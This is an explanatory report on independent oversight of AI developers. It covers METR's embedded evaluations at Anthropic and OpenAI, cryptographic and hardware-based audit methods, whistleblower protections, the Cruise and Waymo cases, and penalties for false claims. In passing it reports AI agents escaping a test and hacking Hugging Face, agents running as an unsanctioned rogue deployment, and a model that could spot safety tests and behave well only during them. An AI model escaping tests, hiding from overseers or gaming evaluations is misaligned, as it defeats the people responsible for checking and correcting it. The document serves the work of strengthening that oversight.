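METR tried out closer access with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and explained how its staff used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which makes METR's concern harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove METR right.

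The companies had no right to approve the report, but until they had agreed which of their secrets it could contain, any of them could have left the pilot without METR announcing it. Readers would then have seen results only from the companies that stayed, without knowing that any had left, as when a vendor commissions five audits and publishes one.

METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it was unusually open in writing that this had affected its judgement about which redactions to oppose. It had avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Each choice may have been reasonable, but together they could make a report somewhat more favourable to the developer than the evidence supports.

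Anthropic has since gone further and begun to give METR staff employee-like access, as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October. Six of them have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive findings but cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

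In its first large study under this arrangement, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

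METR's access gave it a more precise estimate than the public received. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative.

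METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR about what the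 missing evidence means.

Trusting METR is still better than trusting Anthropic, because METR has less to gain from a finding that Anthropic's models are safe. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. But METR's reputation cannot replace the evidence, especially while experts disagree about how to interpret that evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Outsiders can't help develop those methods if they can't see the evidence. Where secrecy is justified, a second evaluator or a government body could read the unredacted version and report whether it agrees.

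In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes looser terms than METR has at Anthropic.

| | Four-company pilot | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI agents used inside each company | Employee-like access for six people | A scope agreed with each assessor |
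| Publication | No company approval | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI may request a delay |
| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information |
| Ending it | Any company could leave silently | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | No law obliges OpenAI to continue |

Four assessors bring more kinds of expertise than one. But if each keeps to its agreed subject, a danger that falls between subjects may go unexamined, and they may be unable to repeat one another's work. A report on whether to release a model is of little use if it arrives after the release. Employees may also be wary of speaking freely after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute in October. One of them linked the dispute to communication with METR, while OpenAI attributed it to the handling of sensitive information.

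### Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s.

An inspector who is on site every day learns what normal looks like and hears about changes before anyone writes them up. The FAA's engineers never learned of the MCAS redesign from Boeing's documents, but one working alongside the MAX's designers might have heard about it in conversation. That engineer would still have had to pass the news on, which the FAA's own test pilots apparently failed to do.

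Daily contact can also lead to capture, in which an inspector comes to see things as the company does. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person told the reviewers they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

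Regulators can rotate inspectors before they get too close to the companies they inspect, but new inspectors take time to become useful. If an evaluator needs six months to understand a developer's systems, moving every two years means spending a quarter of the time learning. Moving every seven years, roughly the longest a nuclear inspector normally stays at one plant, reduces that to about 7%. Seven years is a very long time in AI, so a developer might need a shorter rotation and two evaluators with overlapping terms, one of whom already knows the company.

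Rotation would not remove ties outside the office. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges is clearly right about authority, since a bank cannot send its examiners home and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, while METR can only publish. The staffing complaint also has some merit. The FAA office that failed to understand MCAS had 24 engineers, about ten times as many people as METR assigned to its study at Anthropic. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly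 disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. An evaluator that can disagree publicly provides some check on a developer, though a much weaker one than a bank examiner does.

### Testing by governments

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some frontier models before release. Developers cooperate voluntarily. A few have given these two bodies deeper access than most private evaluators get, including access to internal documents and models' written reasoning.

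These tests can find faults that a developer missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testing helps when the developer wants to know about its mistakes, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the fix had delayed a profitable release.

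Government testers don't need a developer's fees, and they can use classified weapons knowledge that private evaluators may not see. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models, and they worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. They propose that private auditors do most of the work while governments set the standards, accredit the auditors and punish bad audits. The Gujarat experiment supports the last part of this plan, because auditors there reported more honestly once someone other than the plants they audited chose them and checked their readings.

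The United States has so far relied on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Two proposals in Congress would give the government more control. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be the closest equivalent to bank examiners, since a company could not end the arrangement when it disliked a report. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. The Act would also need safeguards against capture as much as any private scheme does.

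The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model's release. If a voluntary test is unfinished on the release date, the company can release the model anyway, but under an approval rule the company would have to wait. Officials would still need independent evidence, because approving a model after reading only the developer's safety report would repeat the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX.

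Approval also requires a lot of testers. Suppose ten companies each release a model every two months, and a review takes one team six weeks. The government would need about seven full-time teams to complete the 60 reviews a year. If it had only three, officials would have to delay releases, shorten the reviews or accept more of the developers' own results.

### Running a test inside protected hardware

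A developer may refuse to give an auditor its model, and the auditor may refuse to share the test questions in case the developer trains the model on them. Some computer chips offer a way round this with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running safety tests inside one.

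The protected hardware starts from software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, and the developer and the auditor both check the signature. The developer then sends in its model, and the auditor sends in the test program and questions, all encrypted so that only the protected area can read them. The hardware runs the test and releases a single overall score.

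It also computes a *hash* each for the model, the test program and the questions. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, because changing even one number in the model would produce a different hash. The chip signs a statement linking these hashes to the score, and the system adds it to a public log. Anyone can then confirm that a model with this hash got this score on this test, without seeing the model or the questions.

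Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's protected hardware with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They had to compress the model to fit it into the available memory, storing its numbers less precisely. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor.

| | Protected hardware, compressed model | Ordinary graphics processor, full model |
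|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The protected system was about 110 times slower and 48 times as expensive. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares a conventional processor without protection to the graphics processor.) Even so, an audit of 30,000 answers, each 100 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), would cost only about $174, although one machine would need 19 days to produce the answers. The cost would matter far more to a company that wanted to answer every customer this way. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

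The accuracy loss came from compressing the model and shortening the text it could handle, since the compressed model scored about the same outside the protected hardware. The chip can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The full model might therefore fail a safety test that the compressed one passes, particularly if the full model is better at the dangerous task.

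Users must also trust the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of protected chips. A developer could run the same audit on chips from different makers, so that outsiders could rely on whichever they trusted. But each chip would then hold the model and the questions, so a flaw in any one design could leak them.

### Proving which model answered

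A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. It is a mathematical proof that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, and others can check it without learning the secret numbers used in the calculation, which in this case are the numbers that make up the model.

The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a file that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each time the model answers a prompt, the developer produces a proof that the committed model generated that answer from that prompt. The user or auditor checks the proof against the commitment. A developer that secretly used a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof.

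Such proofs used to be too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. By August, the start-up Attestable had published early results for a model with 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its system handled 53 to 77 tokens a second on one processor. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company did not say how long a proof took from start to finish or how much memory it needed. Attestable also limited the text to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can normally handle.

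Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the FlashProve system in November. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers some 16 million requests, after which one processor can prove about 110 tokens a second. It also gives figures for a 1,024-token request, whose proof takes up 19 megabytes and takes a user about 17 seconds to check.

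FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. That is too much for a company to accept for every customer, but it is practical for a test. Thirty thousand requests of this length would take one processor a little over three days, and the proofs would fill about 560 gigabytes.

A program can have a bug even when the mathematics behind it is sound. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that their method accepts only true statements. They also wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working program describe the same method. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and confidence in the system still depends partly on trusting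 its developers.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Both methods can show that a particular model produced particular results, but not that the test was the right one. The fraud detector's vendor could prove that its product flags men and women at the same rate even if the detector chose claimants at random. A model that recognised a safety test and behaved well only during it would receive a valid certificate. Someone independent still has to choose the questions and judge whether they resemble real use.

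The model that passed may also differ from the one that customers get. Schnabl and colleagues would solve this by running the public service in protected hardware too. The chip would load only a model whose hash matched the audited model's, and would sign each answer. With FlashProve, the developer would prove that its answers came from the model the auditor had tested, as identified by its commitment. In either case, somebody has to check that the served model matches the audited one, and a developer could still use a different model internally or in a service that offers no proofs.

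An auditor would need proofs of only a random sample of answers. If the developer kept the necessary records, the auditor could pick 300 past answers and ask for proofs of those. By the rule of three, 300 valid proofs would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers came from another model. Proving one answer in every thousand would add only about 7% to the developer's computing costs. The auditor must choose the sample after the developer has sent the answers, because a developer that knew which ones it would have to prove could use the right model only for those.

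These checks also cover only the model. If the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to a customer's bank account, the hash stays the same. Even with flawless cryptography, auditors would still need to examine the rest of the system for configuration drift.

### Leaks, cost and the shortage of evaluators

Developers have good reason to worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

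Evaluators can limit the damage from a leak by sharing less among themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "clean rooms" like those in which companies examine each other's records before a merger. Excluding outsiders would not make the secrets safe, because thieves have already stolen research directly from developers.

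Giving evaluators company laptops and desks, as Anthropic does for METR, keeps secrets on the company's systems, but it could also let the company see which files evaluators open and which tests they plan. Brundage and colleagues recommend that testing environments prevent the developer from watching or influencing tests. A sensible compromise might be for evaluators to read confidential documents on the company's computers but design their tests on their own computers.

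Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost Anthropic about half an hour's revenue at its early 2026 rate. That could ruin a small company, but the fraud detector's vendor doesn't need a frontier audit, because black-box access is enough to check its main claim.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve with money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough in principle for around 70 level 2 audits, but it cannot hire experts as fast as it raised the money, and it competes with developers for them. Access doesn't help an evaluator who lacks the skill to use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

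The shortage of experts also means that a few organisations do much of the checking. METR took part in the four-company pilot, works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. If it misjudges how to test for a particular danger, it may repeat the mistake at several companies, and the matching results would then look like stronger evidence than they are. The most direct way to detect such a mistake is to give a second team the same access without first showing it METR's conclusions, though this would use up scarce experts.

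## Evidence from outside the developer, and penalties for false claims

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it, so an overseer also needs sources of evidence that don't depend on the developer's permission. These include outsiders who record harm or test a product already in use, and employees willing to contradict their employer.

| Source | What it can catch | How late | How a developer can block it |
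|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by others, such as police reports and insurance claims | Harm that somebody noticed and linked to the product | After people have suffered it | Settle cases privately, or withhold how much people use the product |
| Staff | Faults the company knows about, even if they have harmed nobody | Sometimes before release | Threaten dismissal, or limit what staff can see |
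| Outsiders' tests | Faults that show up in use | After release | Ban testing, close testers' accounts, or use the product only internally |

The best outside record of the benefits agency's fraud detector might be at the tribunal that hears claimants' appeals. Suppose the detector wrongly stops 500 people's payments in a year and one in ten of them appeals. The tribunal will see 50 of these cases, probably months later. It can tell that the detector harms people, but not how often, because it doesn't know how many claims the detector handled. It will also never see the frauds that the detector missed.

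Victims sometimes report an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents were responsible. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days. Hugging Face's records could show a break-in, but only OpenAI's logs could show what the agents had been doing beforehand. OpenAI answered the letter without releasing the logs, according to a follow-up from Casar's office. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI may also have limited an independent audit of the incident.

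An early warning can change nothing if it stays inside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats say that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the hack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

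From 2009, Volkswagen sold Americans diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, but an AI company can prevent outside testing by closing a tester's account or keeping its most capable model for its own staff.

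The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents to the state. A victim can therefore contradict a developer's account or report something the developer missed. This wouldn't have helped much with the Hugging Face hack, which California judged to fall below the law's threshold.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. She survived with serious injuries.

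Cruise's leaders and more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Dan Luu's summary of an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. The leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the accident.

Cruise briefed several government bodies that day. It planned to play them the whole video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions afterwards. But Cruise later acknowledged that in three of the meetings, a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Its employees "remained silent" about what the officials had missed, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

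One of the briefings was for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cruise's employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging, and the part of the video that showed it did not play. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but did not correct the written report then or in another it filed ten days after the crash. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise showed journalists an incomplete video.

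NHTSA therefore had both a false report and the video that contradicted it. The omission became public through another regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The department said Cruise had shown it footage ending when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the collision.

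The evidence came from Cruise's own cameras, so the regulators still depended on Cruise. They could have asked the fire crew where they found the woman and compared that location with the point of impact. Regulators could also require companies to upload the footage of every injury crash automatically, before anyone at the company describes it.

More than 100 people knew about the dragging, and none of them corrected the report. Colleagues don't decide independently whether to speak up, since they share the same managers and the same fears. If they decided independently, and each of 100 employees had a 1% chance of telling a regulator, there would have been a 63% chance that at least one would. Many at Cruise may also have assumed that the regulators already knew, because the company had given them the video.

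Cruise stopped all its driverless operations after losing its state permits. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500. That November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and could revive it if Cruise broke the agreement. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

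Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise paid for the report, did not conclude that Cruise had misled regulators intentionally, but ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The report was still valuable, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for its thoroughness and for publishing the findings.

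### Which parts of Waymo's claim outsiders can repeat

Waymo's claim that it has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers is easier to check than Cruise's report was, because much of the data is outside Waymo's control.

| Step | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Count Waymo's crashes | Mostly, because Waymo has to report them to NHTSA, which publishes the reports |
| Count the miles Waymo has driven | No, because the total comes from Waymo |
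| Calculate how often human drivers crash | Yes, from police records and public estimates of traffic |
| Adjust for the streets Waymo uses | Partly, because this needs Waymo's record of where its cars went |

An outsider can also calculate how much each doubtful step affects the result. NHTSA estimates that about a third of crashes that injure people go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 73%. Overstating the mileage total of 271.3 million by 10% would matter less, since the true reduction would still be about 80%. Waymo's cars would lose their whole advantage over human drivers only if they had driven fewer than about 49 million miles, and so large an exaggeration would be hard to hide from the cities where they drive.

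A larger risk is that Waymo writes its own crash reports, as Cruise did. Other people's records offer some protection, because an injured person can file an insurance claim whatever Waymo reports. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo published a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. They found two claims for bodily injury, when human drivers would have been expected to cause about 26. The study isn't fully independent, because it used Waymo's mileage and some of its authors worked for Waymo, but Waymo would find it difficult to hide many injuries from both the police and the insurers.

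No police force keeps standardized records of the harm people do with a chatbot's help, and there is no public estimate of how often they would have done the same harm without it. A frontier AI company could still publish how many requests its models handle and how many incidents it knows of, so that outsiders could compare these figures with victims' reports.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

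Employees can reveal a danger before it harms anyone, but they may lose a great deal by doing so. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They point out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, while many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal.

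| Law or proposal | Who has protection | What they may report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | All employees | Breaches of SB 53, including false statements about catastrophic risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for the most serious risks | Catastrophic dangers, even if no law has been broken | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | In force |
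| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees | "Substantial and specific" dangers to the public, and breaches of the law | Bill in Congress |
| Amendment to the US defence bill | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the bill above | Proposed |

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they have reasonable cause to believe it could lead to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who counts as such staff, and an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not be covered. Early drafts covered more people, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

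Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send a quarterly summary of the reports to all directors except those a report implicates. This requirement could have helped the OpenAI employees whose warnings reached only executives.

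In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, it must prove that it had another reason. This helps the employee considerably, because the company usually has the evidence. The directive covers only breaches of the law, but an employee who reports that a developer has ignored a systemic risk would often be reporting a breach of the AI Act.

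The United States has no federal law of this kind. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and he and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed the defence bill amendment in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes some protections. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

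### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the hack independently.

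OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

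The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email, but said OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.

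Nobody outside OpenAI can decide between these accounts from what both sides have published. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while warning of a real danger, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for privacy. They also make it harder for the researchers to prove what they did or didn't share. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what information the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them.

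In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded assessors, so it has not used the dismissals to end METR's work. But METR could keep its access and still learn less if employees are nervous about answering its questions.

SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who warned METR about a catastrophic danger. According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. Lawmakers could add accredited evaluators to that list. Until they do, a developer and an evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may discuss, and the developer could promise not to punish honest answers. An outside arbitrator with access to the messages could then settle disputes without publishing secrets.

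### Fines, lawsuits and the value of a claim

Cruise's federal fines came to $2 million. Suppose that hiding the dragging would have saved the company $100 million by preventing a temporary suspension. Under the honesty condition, a $2 million penalty makes that lie unprofitable only if the chance of detection is at least 98%. If the chance is 50%, the same penalty deters only lies worth $2 million or less.

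American courts can fine a company up to twice what it gained from a crime. At that maximum, a company can't expect to profit from lying if its chance of being caught is at least one in three, however large the gain. Such fines would be a better penalty for AI companies than a fixed maximum like SB 53's, because their revenue can grow much faster than lawmakers update the law.

Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than the fines. If the lie cost the company $900 million more than an honest report would have, in addition to the fines, a detection chance of about 10% would be enough to make lying unprofitable. Even so, this risk did not make Cruise candid. A penalty deters only people who consider it, and Cruise's leaders seem to have been thinking about the next day's headlines.

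The effect of a penalty also depends on what the government has to prove. Prosecutors who charge a company with deceiving a regulator usually have to show that it did so knowingly, as they alleged in Boeing's case, so a conviction is unlikely if the company believed what it said. Under consumer-protection law, however, the FTC can act against a misleading accuracy claim without proving that the company knew it was false, which gives developers a reason to test a product before advertising it. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, which weakens the deterrent.

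Under securities law, investors can sue if a false safety claim led them to pay too much for a company's shares. They have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. Damages can reach billions of dollars, which might deter even a frontier developer. But the money goes to shareholders, and the company may owe nothing for a lie that harms the public without affecting the share price.

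Strict liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful and honest. This changes the value of an assurance most when the developer doesn't know whether its product is safe, rather than when it is lying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a program for hospitals is unsafe, and an unsafe one would cause injuries costing $10 million. Replacing a test that catches one in ten unsafe programs with one that catches nine in ten would reduce the developer's expected liability by $1.6 million. If the better test costs less than that, the developer has a financial reason to run it, and an overseer has more reason to believe the result.

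From 9 December 2026, European Union rules apply strict liability to software, including AI. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that its product was defective. This is nearly the reverse of the presumption that helped convict subpostmasters in England. But the rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses, so a claimant whose benefits the fraud detector wrongly stopped might get nothing. In the United States, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

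Neither strict liability nor fines can make a company pay more than it owns, so a small developer might ignore the risk of a catastrophe that would cost many times that amount. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy.

### When penalties make companies say less

Companies may respond to heavy penalties by saying less. Lawyers may advise a developer to publish only the figures it is required to, and engineers may stop putting their doubts in writing. Securities law already gives companies some reason to stay silent, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that under the main antifraud rule, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission.

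A serious objection to punishing false statements without also requiring true ones is that it can encourage silence. If a false incident report costs a company $10 million and a missing one costs $1 million, a company that is unsure what happened is better off filing nothing. The penalty for silence therefore has to be at least as large. The overseer also has to specify what a report must contain. NHTSA had a case against Cruise because the agency's form required a description of what happened after the crash. If the form had asked only about the collision, Cruise could have followed the rule without mentioning that its car then dragged a pedestrian.

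Companies also need a safe way to correct their mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and other individuals in American aviation have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI developers could waive the fine for an honest error that the company corrects within, say, 30 days, but not for one that somebody else exposes first.

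An overseer could also set small penalties for honest mistakes in voluntary publications, such as research papers and blog posts, and large ones for false answers to questions that a regulator requires developers to answer. Some developers would probably still publish less, so the overseer would lose some useful information, but it would still get answers to the questions it asked.
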